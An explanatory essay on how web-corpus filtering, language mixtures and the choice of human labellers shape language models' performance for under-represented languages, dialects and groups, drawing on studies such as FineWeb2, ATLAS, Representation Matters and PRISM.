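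Language identifiers also give each page a confidence score, and developers discard pages that score below some threshold. mC4, an older multilingual corpus, used a threshold of 70 percent for every language. Pages in languages with close relatives are less likely to pass, because identifiers give them lower scores. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes an open corpus in more than 1,000 languages with a separate threshold for each. The threshold is one standard deviation below the language's median confidence, but always between 30 and 90 percent. In the paper's experiments, models learned Swahili best with a threshold of about 30 percent. Even that threshold removed almost 65 percent of the pages labelled as Swahili, though many of the removed pages were presumably in other languages.

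Mislabelled pages can also outnumber the correct ones in a small language's corpus. Suppose a crawl has a million pages in one language and a thousand in a closely related one, and the language identifier assigns 1 percent of the larger language's pages to the smaller one. The smaller language's corpus will then contain 10,000 wrong pages and at most 1,000 right ones. Penedo and colleagues report that wrong-language text sometimes makes up more than 90 percent of such corpora.

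*Quality at a Glance* (2021), an earlier audit, found even worse corpora. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check samples of about 100 lines from 205 corpora, each for one language. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences. In mC4, 72 percent of sentences were correct if every language counted equally, but 93 percent if languages counted in proportion to how much text they had. A developer who looked only at the second figure could easily miss the problem. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest corpora, so the first figure is probably too low for mC4's languages as a whole.

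To remove such errors from *FineWeb2*, Penedo and colleagues compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. In about a third of the languages, more than 10 percent of documents contained none of the listed words, and the researchers discarded these documents. This rule was too strict for some languages, including English-based pidgins, so they kept documents that failed it if the web address pointed to the right language. The Lagos recipe might stay in the dataset only if its address contained a clue such as Nigeria's ".ng".

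Much of the text that survives comes from a narrow range of sources. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 70 percent of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A developer can therefore truthfully claim to include a language while having almost no text that its speakers wrote to one another.

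### Quality filters and blocklists

Developers also try to remove spam, menus and gibberish. Some of their filters are simple rules based on features such as word length and punctuation. Rules that suit English can fail for other languages, since Chinese words are shorter and German words are longer. Penedo and colleagues adjusted the rules to each language, mostly using statistics from that language's Wikipedia. But some Wikipedias contained so much English that the automatically generated lists of common words included many English ones.

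Other filters learn from examples of supposedly good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated places.

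Each of these effects was modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score was about one point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation between newspapers. Subject matter made a much larger difference, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than those about food. Some of the gap between schools may therefore come from what the students wrote about.

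The scores were also a poor guide to other kinds of quality. Articles from unreliable news sources scored as high as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored lower than non-fiction. If the identifier has labelled the Lagos recipe as English, the recipe may have to pass a filter like this one, and it could score low because it is about food and doesn't read like a newspaper. Gururangan and colleagues measured only the filter's scores, and did not test whether models trained on the filtered text worked worse for people in poorer places.

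A blocklist is a cruder filter. The one used for C4 removed every page that contained any word from a list of sexual terms and slurs. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to sort pages by dialect and found that the blocklist had removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Only about 31 percent of the removed pages were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The blocklist removed pages regardless of who was using a word, although some slurs are much less offensive when members of the group they refer to use them.

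The exact percentages are doubtful because the classifier was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American English to check a sample of its results. Among texts the classifier labeled with at least 90 percent confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23 percent. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. But the blocklist does seem to remove the dialect disproportionately. Deas and colleagues also used a different classifier that looks for grammatical features, such as "he be driving", and found that every feature it covers was rarer after the blocklist was applied.

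In a search of 12 corpora of mostly English text, documents in African American English made up 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, and 0.18 percent of RedPajama-v2, which is filtered relatively little. These figures are probably too high because of mistakes by the classifier used to identify African American English. Of 16 more recent filters, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English.

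Filters are only part of the cause. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation in the dialect higher than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts exist online. The text that does reach a corpus can also misrepresent the dialect's speakers. The native speakers thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by someone like them. Most of these texts did not seem to be written by a person, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

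Some developers have stopped using quality filters. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists RefinedWeb and Dolma among the corpora built without them, and says it is an open question whether the filters help. Deas and colleagues searched both corpora and found that African American English made up 0.12 percent of documents in each, compared with 0.07 percent in C4. This is consistent with filters removing the dialect, but the corpora also differ in their sources.

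### Copies and machine translations

Developers remove duplicates by grouping pages with nearly the same wording and keeping one from each group. This should help writers whose work nobody copies, because a text that appears on hundreds of sites then counts only once. Penedo and colleagues partly reversed this effect. Their quality filters rejected pages with no copies or very many copies more often than pages with a moderate number, so they repeated some of the moderately copied pages up to ten times in the training data, while pages without copies generally appeared once.

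Models trained on this version scored higher on tests. But a writer republished by a few other sites may now count ten times as much as one who was never republished. Penedo and colleagues did not measure which communities gain or lose from this.

Machine translation poses a different problem, because it adds text in a language without adding anything its speakers wrote. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) grouped 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages with their translations. Among sentences with at least one translation, those in the ten languages with the most text belonged to groups covering four languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least text. The more languages a group covered, the worse its translations were, which suggests that machines produced them. A small sample of the English originals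 came mostly from low-quality articles on topics such as deciding to be happy, probably written to earn advertising money.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured translation quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and could not calculate the translated share of all text for the 36 smallest languages. The web pages they studied date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots made it easy to publish synthetic text in bulk. Languages that translation software doesn't support would largely avoid this problem.

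Some developers now deliberately add translations to their training data. DatologyAI (2026) found in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* that translating arbitrary English pages into other languages helped models only slightly, but translating carefully chosen ones helped more. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in showing that selection matters. Even if the translations are good, a model that learns Bengali from them is still learning from what English speakers wrote.

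### The language mixture and what developers disclose

Finally, the developer decides how much of each language to use, and this choice can matter more than all the filters. About 60 percent of the documents that Penedo and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl failed their test for English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 8 percent of Meta's training text for Llama 3 was non-English. DatologyAI gave 13 languages other than English less than 8 percent of its mixture in total. The last two figures count tokens, the word fragments that models process, rather than documents, and some of the remaining text is computer code. Even so, this choice probably excludes most of the non-English text that developers could use.

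Corpora from 2025 and 2026 tailor their filtering to individual languages more than earlier ones did. Penedo and colleagues adjusted their rules for each language in *FineWeb2*, and DatologyAI built a separate filter for each of its languages. Models trained on *FineWeb2* beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, although models trained on corpora that experts had built for a single language sometimes did better still. But careful filtering can't supply missing text. DatologyAI took its non-English text from *FineWeb2*, which has 699 million documents in Russian but only 22 million in Hindi and 15 million in Bengali.

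Leading developers disclose little about the mix of text they train on. Longpre and colleagues found that only one report from a proprietary lab, Llama 3's, discussed how multilingual training scales, and only briefly. This doesn't show how many labs disclose their mix, since a lab could do that without discussing scaling. But Deas and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot examine the training corpora of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

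Researchers therefore rely on substitutes for commercial training data. Deas and colleagues studied open corpora, including some that imitate commercial ones, and Gururangan and colleagues had to rebuild OpenAI's filter. Burkert and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl to stand for its share of training data, but that share measures what developers could have used rather than what they did use. Two companies could start from the same crawl and give Bengali very different weights. Developers may also have licensed books or commissioned text that no crawl contains. When a model does badly in Bengali, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer had little Bengali text or chose not to use it.

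### Consent and control

Collecting more text from under-represented groups could make training data more representative, but many of the writers never agreed to help train a model. Robots.txt lets a website's owner object to crawling but gives no such choice to the people who post there. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that owners are withdrawing permission more often, especially for high-quality sources. For instance, researchers are no longer allowed to use JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses' publications in some 300 languages. Such a withdrawal probably matters little for English, but it can remove much of the available text in a small language.

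Collecting more text could also harm the people it is meant to help. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting African American English without its speakers' consent and involvement could expose private information and spread caricatures of how they talk. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. Those users may still want a chatbot to understand their dialect, so a developer might include it in the training data without steering the model toward writing in it.

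Checking whether a corpus is representative can intrude on people's privacy, because someone has to find out who wrote the text. Gururangan and colleagues warn that recording authors' demographic details at scale would imply invasive surveillance. They used census figures for each school's area instead of profiling individual students. They also kept the articles private and trained no models on them, because the students were minors who had not consented. Dodge and colleagues similarly classified text by dialect rather than classifying its authors. These precautions protect writers but weaken the evidence, as the dialect classifier's mistakes show.

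Another approach is to give communities more control. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues argue that contributors should own their data, and they offered authorship of their paper to volunteers who labelled at least 100 documents. But their open licence lets others use the dataset without asking the volunteers, and the people who wrote the web pages had no part in the arrangement. Real control would include the right to refuse. Refusing also has a drawback, because if a small community withholds its writing, developers can still train models on its language using scripture, machine translations and mislabelled pages.

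## Why does a small share of the data lead to worse performance?

Burkert and colleagues found that, across 29 languages, a language's average translation score had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of the web text in Common Crawl. Web share statistically accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in scores (0.86² ≈ 0.74).

On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in a language's share of the data counts as one equal step. German's share is about 60,000 times as large as Fijian's, or nearly five steps, and German scored 0.88 while Fijian scored 0.29. Each step therefore goes with a gain of roughly 0.12. If more text causes better translation, a million extra pages would help Fijian a great deal but barely improve German.

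But the correlation could be this strong even if the amount of text made little difference, because related languages often have both similar grammar and similar amounts of text. The 29 languages are therefore not independent cases. Burkert and colleagues checked for this and found much the same correlation among the ten Indo-European languages (0.86) as among the other 19 (0.84).

Developers' investment in particular languages is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to Burkert and colleagues, every major developer gives dedicated post-training and testing to the ten best-resourced languages in the study. These include Korean and Arabic, which have fewer web pages than Czech or Indonesian. A model may therefore do well in German partly because its developer tuned and tested it in German. Similarity to English could also play a part, and exceptions such as Maltese show that web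 share is not the only factor.

To find out whether the amount of text matters, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else the same. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models, but researchers have done it with smaller models they trained themselves.

### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the training data:

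error for group g ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups together. Researchers estimate the other symbols from experiments:

- σ² measures the part of the error that only the group's own data can reduce.
- τ² measures the part that data from any group can reduce.
- δ is the error that remains however much data of this kind the developer collects.
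- p and q set how quickly the error falls as the data grows. If p is 1, doubling the group's data halves the σ² part. If p is 0.5, halving it takes four times as much data.

Suppose a model predicts the rent of flats in two cities from their size. An extra square metre adds the same amount to the rent in both cities, but one city is more expensive overall. Rents from either city help the model learn the price of a square metre, which belongs to the τ² part. Only rents from the more expensive city help it learn how much more expensive that city is, which belongs to the σ² part. Languages may work similarly. A model might learn chemistry from English text and use it in Fijian, but it needs Fijian text to learn Fijian verbs.

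In the formula, an added example lowers a group's error more when the group has few examples, which offers a simple explanation of why a small share hurts. With p = 1, going from 100 examples to 200 halves the σ² part of a group's error, while going from 10,000 to 10,100 lowers it by only 1 percent. Taking 100 examples from a large group and adding 100 to a small one therefore barely raises the large group's error.

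The formula depends on how much data a group has, not on its share of the total. If the total stays the same, a smaller share means less data, but a group with a small share of an enormous corpus may still have plenty of data.

The formula also assumes that everyone agrees which answers are right, so it describes quality gaps but not preference gaps. Rolf and colleagues warn that if labellers systematically misrepresent a group, choosing training data so that a model scores well on their labels won't serve that group.

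### The best share for a minority

According to the formula, even a developer who cares only about average error should usually not match each group's share of the data to its share of the population.

Suppose the developer can afford n examples. The average error weights each group's error by γ, the group's share of the population. Because n is fixed, the τ² and δ parts stay the same however the developer divides the examples. If a group supplies a share α of the data, it adds this much to the rest of the average error:

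γ · σ² / (α · n)^p

Moving one example from group A to group B lowers this quantity for B and raises it for A. At the best division the two changes cancel out, since otherwise moving another example would still help. The effect of one example is proportional to γσ² / α^(p+1), which is the rate at which the expression above changes with α. This has to be equal for all groups, so the best share is

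α proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose p is 1, and a minority makes up 10 percent of the population and has the same σ² as everyone else. The exponent is then 1/2, so the minority's and majority's shares of the data should be in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3. Even a developer who wants only to minimise average error should therefore collect 25 percent of the data from the minority.

The table gives the σ² part of the error for three ways of dividing the data, in units of σ²/n.

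| Minority's share of data | Minority's error | Majority's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In this example, raising the minority's share of the data from 10 to 25 percent cuts its error by 60 percent and raises the majority's by 20 percent. Average error falls by 20 percent, but the minority's error is still three times the majority's. An equal split removes that gap, and average error is no higher than with the original 10 percent share, which mirrors the population.

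The 25 percent figure depends on the constants, though. With p = 0.5, the best share is about 19 percent, and it approaches 10 percent as p approaches zero. With p = 1, the minority's best share would be slightly less than 10 percent if its σ² were a tenth of the majority's, and more than 25 percent if its σ² were larger than the majority's.

### Experiments with five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on photographs, images of skin lesions, book reviews, online course records and census records. They trained small prediction models, not language models. For each dataset, they divided the data into two groups, kept the total number of training examples fixed, and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent.

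The groups' errors often changed considerably while the average barely moved. In the photographs, the average error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the pictures, with vehicles making up the rest. For skin lesions, it rose when fewer than 20 percent of the images came from patients aged 55 or over. Between these extremes, a developer who looked only at the average could easily miss that one group's error was much higher than it needed to be.

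A developer who can't collect more data can give each example from a small group more weight in training. If a group has a tenth of the data it should have, each of its examples gets ten times the usual weight. When Rolf and colleagues tested this, it helped most when a group had almost no data. It made little difference for the course and census records, and it made the predictions of book ratings worse. On the two image datasets, they also tried training the model to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, and this worked better than weighting.

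Both methods helped less than dividing the data well, and they made little difference once the data was well divided. Reweighting adds no new information, so if ten examples each count a hundred times, the model learns the quirks of those ten.

The formula matched the general shape of the results, but its estimated constants were unstable because quite different values fit the same data. Estimates of p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54 and often differed between the two groups in a dataset, although the calculation of the best share assumes that both groups have the same p.

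This instability makes the formula too unreliable to set quotas for data collection, though it is useful for understanding the direction of the effect. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy, then calculated how to divide a new sample to minimise the error for whichever genre had the higher error. On average, that error was lower with the calculated division than with an equal or proportional one. But when they repeated the exercise with ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a new sample of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002 percent to 82 percent.

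Data from other groups may also worsen a model's performance on a given group. Rolf and colleagues trained a model on 16,965 skin images from several medical studies. The largest study supplied 7,401 of these, all of harmless lesions. When they left this study out, the model got better at telling malignant from harmless lesions in the other studies. The chance that it ranked a random malignant lesion above a random harmless one rose from 89.0 to 90.5 percent.

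### Effective data in language models

In *ATLAS*, Longpre and colleagues ran similar experiments with language models. Across 774 training runs, they varied the amount of text, the mix of languages and the size of the model, from 10 million to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They then measured how well each model predicted unseen text in a given language.

In their formula, error falls as the model grows and as its "effective data" in the target language grows. Effective data is a sum:

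effective data = text in the target language + (weight × text in each of a few other languages) + (weight × all remaining text)

The weights measure cross-lingual transfer. If Spanish had a weight of 0.2 for Portuguese, five tokens of Spanish would help a model learn Portuguese as much as one token of Portuguese.

Each amount in the sum also carries a discount for repetition. A developer who has only U tokens of unique text in a language can go through them several times, but later passes teach the model less. If the model sees D tokens in total, including repeats, they are worth

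U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ measures how quickly repeated text loses its value. If λ were 0.5, for example, four passes through a corpus would be worth about 2.6 times as much as one, and no number of passes could be worth more than three times as much. A developer can therefore raise a small language's share of the training text by repeating it, but only up to a point.

The training runs are much better evidence of cause than the correlation with web share. Longpre and colleagues trained separate models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, using the same methods for each and no post-training, so differences in developers' investment can't explain the results. As the models and the computing budget grew, error fell at similar rates in all six languages. Progress in Hindi and Swahili then slowed as the models trained repeatedly on the same text. Both languages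 seem to benefit from extra text at least as much as English does, but they fall behind because there isn't enough of it.

Text in other languages also matters. When the researchers tested the formula on training runs they had not used to fit it, a version that counted only text in the target language explained 70 percent of the variation in multilingual models' error. A version that also counted text in other languages explained 98 percent. Giving the main languages their own weights in the formula also helped, raising the share explained for new mixtures of languages from 66 to 82 percent.

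### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues measured transfer between two languages by comparing a model trained only on a target language with one trained half on the target and half on a source language. If the mixed model needs twice as much text in total to reach the same error, the source language has neither helped nor harmed, and the transfer score is 0. The score is positive if the mixed model needs less text than that and negative if it needs more.

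Pairs of languages with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Belonging to the same language family also helped, but less. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps because the model can reuse word fragments. Both averages are negative, so a source language that made up half the training text typically hindered learning of the target language somewhat. The scores improved as models grew.

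English was among the five most helpful source languages for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much the second helped the first, although French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with all the other languages.

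The evidence is weakest for the smaller languages. The researchers measured fewer than 100 of the 1,444 combinations directly, all of them among ten widely spoken languages such as English, Chinese and Hindi. They estimated the rest from a less demanding experiment, in which they trained a multilingual model further on one language and tracked its error in the others. The estimates were accurate for the pairs they could check, but none of those pairs included a language like Pashto.

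How well a model predicts Chinese can depend on which other languages it is trained on. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, trained two models of the same size on the same amount of text, half of it Chinese. The other half was nearly all Spanish for one model and nearly all Japanese for the other. The model with more Japanese was considerably better at predicting Chinese. Japanese and Chinese belong to different language families, but they share many written words.

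The share of Chinese was identical in the two models, so a language's own share doesn't fully determine how well a model learns it. But when Cao and colleagues estimated how much each language in the training data contributed to a model's performance in a given language, that language's own text generally contributed the most. The pattern was almost the same in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters, although both are tiny by current standards.

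A language such as Amharic, whose script few other languages use, may therefore gain relatively little from the rest of the corpus. But sharing a script does not make up for having too little text. Guarani, Quechua and Fijian use the Latin alphabet, as English does, yet they had the lowest scores that Burkert and colleagues highlighted.

### The cost of adding languages

Languages can also compete for room in a model. Researchers use the term "curse of multilinguality" for the finding that adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse in each of them. Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares and fitted this formula:

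error = floor + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the size of the model and D is the amount of text in each language. The floor, A, B, α and β are constants. To handle more languages equally well, a model needs to be larger (0.11 is positive) but needs slightly less text in each language (−0.04 is negative), since on balance training on one language helps with the others.

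Suppose a developer wants to go from 10 languages to 40 without doing worse in the first 10. According to the formula, the way to do this with the least computation is to make the model 1.4 times as large and use 2.74 times as much text in total. Since that text is divided among four times as many languages, each one needs 32 percent less than before. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation as before, which is only slightly less computation than training four separate models with 10 languages each. But the reduction in text per language is a substantial benefit for languages that are short of text.

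Longpre and colleagues found further evidence that languages with little training data gain from sharing a model. They compared training a model from scratch on one language with further training a multilingual model on that language. Training from scratch gave better results only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The *FineWeb2* corpus has about 25 billion tokens of Hindi and 39 billion of Bengali, so a developer would have to train on either set several times before a model trained from scratch could catch up.

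The formula for adding languages assumes that every language has an equal share of the training data. Real corpora are not divided equally, so the formula can't predict how adding more English would affect a model's performance in Bengali. It also describes error in predicting text, which may not correspond closely to the quality of the answers users get.

### Groups whose share makes no difference

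More data from a group does not always improve a model's performance on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models to classify chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They then trained each model further on equally sized sets of examples in which a group's share ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

The share of the data affected accuracy for some groups but not others. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether all or none of the additional images came from them. The skin model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one collection if the additional training included no images from that collection.

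The obvious explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from more data. Groups did not consistently gain more if they were rare in the original training data, if the model had been least accurate for them, or if one of the two possible answers was much more common than the other. For example, X-rays of patients with medical support devices made up less than 20 percent of the original data, yet adding more of them did not improve the model's results for these patients.

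Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of having a small share of the data depends on how differently the model represents the groups. A model turns each input into a list of numbers. If X-rays of older and younger patients with the same disease produce similar numbers, whatever the model learns from one group also works for the other, but if the numbers differ, the model has to learn about each group separately.

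In one experiment, a model sorted handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into odd and even. Changing the share of red digits in the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. Removing the digits below 5 sharply reduced accuracy on those digits, and the same happened with the digits above 5. A model that has seen only red 7s can tell that a green 7 is odd, but seeing 1s and 3s doesn't teach it that 7s are odd.

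They also proved a limit on how much the balance of groups can affect a group's accuracy. The proof measures the distance between the model's representations of two groups, which is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose this distance is at most ε for inputs with the same correct answer, and a developer retrains only the last step of the model, which turns the representation into an answer. Then changing the balance of groups can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, the group's accuracy can change by at most two percentage points.

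The theorem guarantees only that balance matters little when groups are close together, but the experiments suggest that it usually does matter when they are far apart. Groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data, including when the researchers trained whole models from scratch, although the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93.

To test whether distance is the cause, the researchers also trained a model to push the groups closer together. The distance fell by about 13 percent, and the model's slight sensitivity to each group's share of the data disappeared. This is only weak evidence that distance is the cause, because the sensitivity was so small to begin with.

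These findings may not carry over fully to chatbots. Alloula and colleagues studied models that choose between two answers, and they leave the balance of languages in large language models to future work. A chatbot might represent a question similarly in English and Spanish, and so understand both, but answering in Spanish also requires Spanish words and grammar. A group's share of the data may therefore matter more for writing answers than for understanding questions.

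Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their results to justify spending less on data from marginalised groups. They also caution that a finding about broad groups, such as white and non-white patients, may not apply to the smaller groups within them.

### Poor data as a cause of interference

DatologyAI, a data-curation company, argues in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* that languages interfere with one another mainly because of poor data, which developers can correct, rather than because models lack room for them.

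The company trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. It kept these shares the same and changed only the quality of the text. Improving just the English half raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9 percent of their original value. Scores rose in every language except Bengali, and the gains tended to be larger for languages similar to English, such as Spanish and French. When the company improved both halves, scores in the other language rose by 16.9 percent. Improving the non-English half also raised English scores by an average of 1.2 percent.

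In a larger test, the company trained models on a trillion tokens of its full mixture, which included only about 6 billion tokens in each of the 13 languages. The models did as well in these languages as open models trained with 4 to 10 times as much computing power. A model can evidently do well in a language that makes up a small share of its data if the total is large and the text is good.

These results don't refute the curse of multilinguality. The controlled experiments always used two languages in equal amounts, so they couldn't test what happens when many languages share a model's limited capacity. Bengali has among the least text of the 13 languages, but still far more than Fijian or Guarani. The tests used multiple-choice questions about knowledge, reasoning and reading, and didn't measure how well the models wrote.

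Some of the interference that Longpre and colleagues measured could come from poor data rather than from adding a small language itself. They used a large web corpus, where the text for a small language comes with mislabelled pages and other junk.

### When a small share does the most harm

A small share of the data hurts performance most when it leaves a group with very little text in absolute terms. If a corpus of a trillion tokens had the same proportions as Common Crawl, it would contain about 6.5 billion tokens of Arabic and only a million of Fijian, which is probably less than ten novels. Each language would make up less than 1 percent of the corpus, but doubling the amount of text would improve performance much more in Fijian. Training repeatedly on the same small amount of Fijian text would soon stop helping.

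A small share of the data also matters more when text from other groups can't fill the gap. An older person who asks a medical question in standard English can benefit from what younger people have written about the same illness, so having little text by older writers may do little harm. The rest of the corpus helps a Guarani speaker much less, especially when the model has to write in Guarani. It is also less help with facts that only one community writes about, such as local laws, even if that community writes in English. Dialects probably fall in between. A model may understand much of what someone writes in African American English because it has learned mainstream English, but it needs examples of the dialect to write it well.

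Finally, a small share of the data is likely to reduce performance more in small models, which have less capacity to divide among languages. A small open model that can run on a cheap phone may therefore work less well for speakers of small languages than a larger model trained on the same text.

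## Who gives the feedback, and should they mirror the public?

A pretraining corpus contains the writing of millions of people, but about 40 labellers supplied the human judgments for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Each of them had far more influence on the model than almost anyone who wrote a web page. If labellers want different things from a chatbot than its users do, preference training can create preference gaps. Labellers can also leave a quality gap in place. If none of them reads Pashto, for example, they can't notice a bad answer in Pashto.

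### The early labeller pools

OpenAI hired the InstructGPT labellers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes them as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that about half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Still, almost all the training data was in English, and labellers sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak.

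OpenAI also favoured applicants who agreed with its own researchers on a test task. The labellers it hired still agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so the data rarely shows where labellers disagreed. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who were admitted from a waiting list that began with the company's own employees. The researchers acknowledged that neither the labellers nor the customers represented the people the model would affect.

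Anthropic relied more on Americans. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company sent its most important tasks to about 30 regular workers. Roughly half came from Upwork and half were US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's weekly comparisons, partly because Anthropic paid them by the task.

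In a related project, 324 workers in the United States tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that 66 percent of them had a college degree, twice the census figure of 33 percent. The share who were white, 79 percent, was close to the census figure of 76 percent. About 50 of the workers wrote some 80 percent of the attacks.

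A few people also did much of the work for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. Five of its 56 contractors supplied about half the data. A demographic table that counts every labeller once can therefore misrepresent whose judgments a model learned from. For example, a pool of 56 could match the public's ages and incomes even if five graduates in their twenties made half the judgments.

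*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its early chatbot, gives the demographics of the raters and notes that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that the labellers were more likely to be white and American. It argues that, for tasks on which people may disagree, the labellers should include members of the groups a model will affect.

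### What developers disclose now

Developers have published much less about the labellers for newer models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Most developers explained what form the judgments took, such as a choice between two answers, but gave few details about how they selected and trained labellers or how the labellers' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis also criticised recent documents for not disclosing how companies collect human feedback.

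His survey doesn't cover the models of 2026, so it can't show whether developers have since become more open. Coyne, writing in 2026, still drew on papers from 2022 to describe how OpenAI and Anthropic choose labellers. Outsiders therefore know a fair amount about the labellers for now-obsolete models but very little about those for newer ones.

Ordinary users also give feedback, for example when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that this opened the feedback process to people in 193 countries. But users decide whether to respond, and those who do may differ from those who don't. It is also unclear how much their choices matter, since Lodoen and Orchard can only presume that OpenAI uses these choices to train later reward models.

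### Which models different groups prefer

Because developers keep their data private, the evidence on whether groups judge answers differently comes from academic studies and from companies that recruit participants. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what made an answer good. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

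Participants in different regions ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking, one version of Llama was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation could be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the rankings varied so much that the ten leading models were hard to tell apart.

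Some of the difference could also come from what people talked about. Older participants brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones, for example, and some models did much better on controversial topics than on everyday ones. But differences between individuals persisted within groups of matching prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?"

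Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They took a sample of Americans that roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and randomly drew a small group from it. They identified the model this group rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited the whole sample and particular groups within it. They repeated this many times for groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and for groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

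Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 men also tended to choose worse models for the population than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. The men's groups were less likely to reach some levels of average satisfaction and no more likely to reach any other.

The all-white groups seemed to choose slightly better than mixed groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. This is possibly because white people make up most of the sample, so a group drawn only from them predicts the average well. As in Rolf and colleagues' experiments with photographs and skin images, a good average can hide worse results for a smaller group.

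When Americans in the study saw the most popular model alongside three others, they rated it highest only 45 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The 21 models included none that most people preferred, so no way of sampling labellers could have found one. The test also involved choosing among finished models, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when a developer trains a model on one group's judgments.

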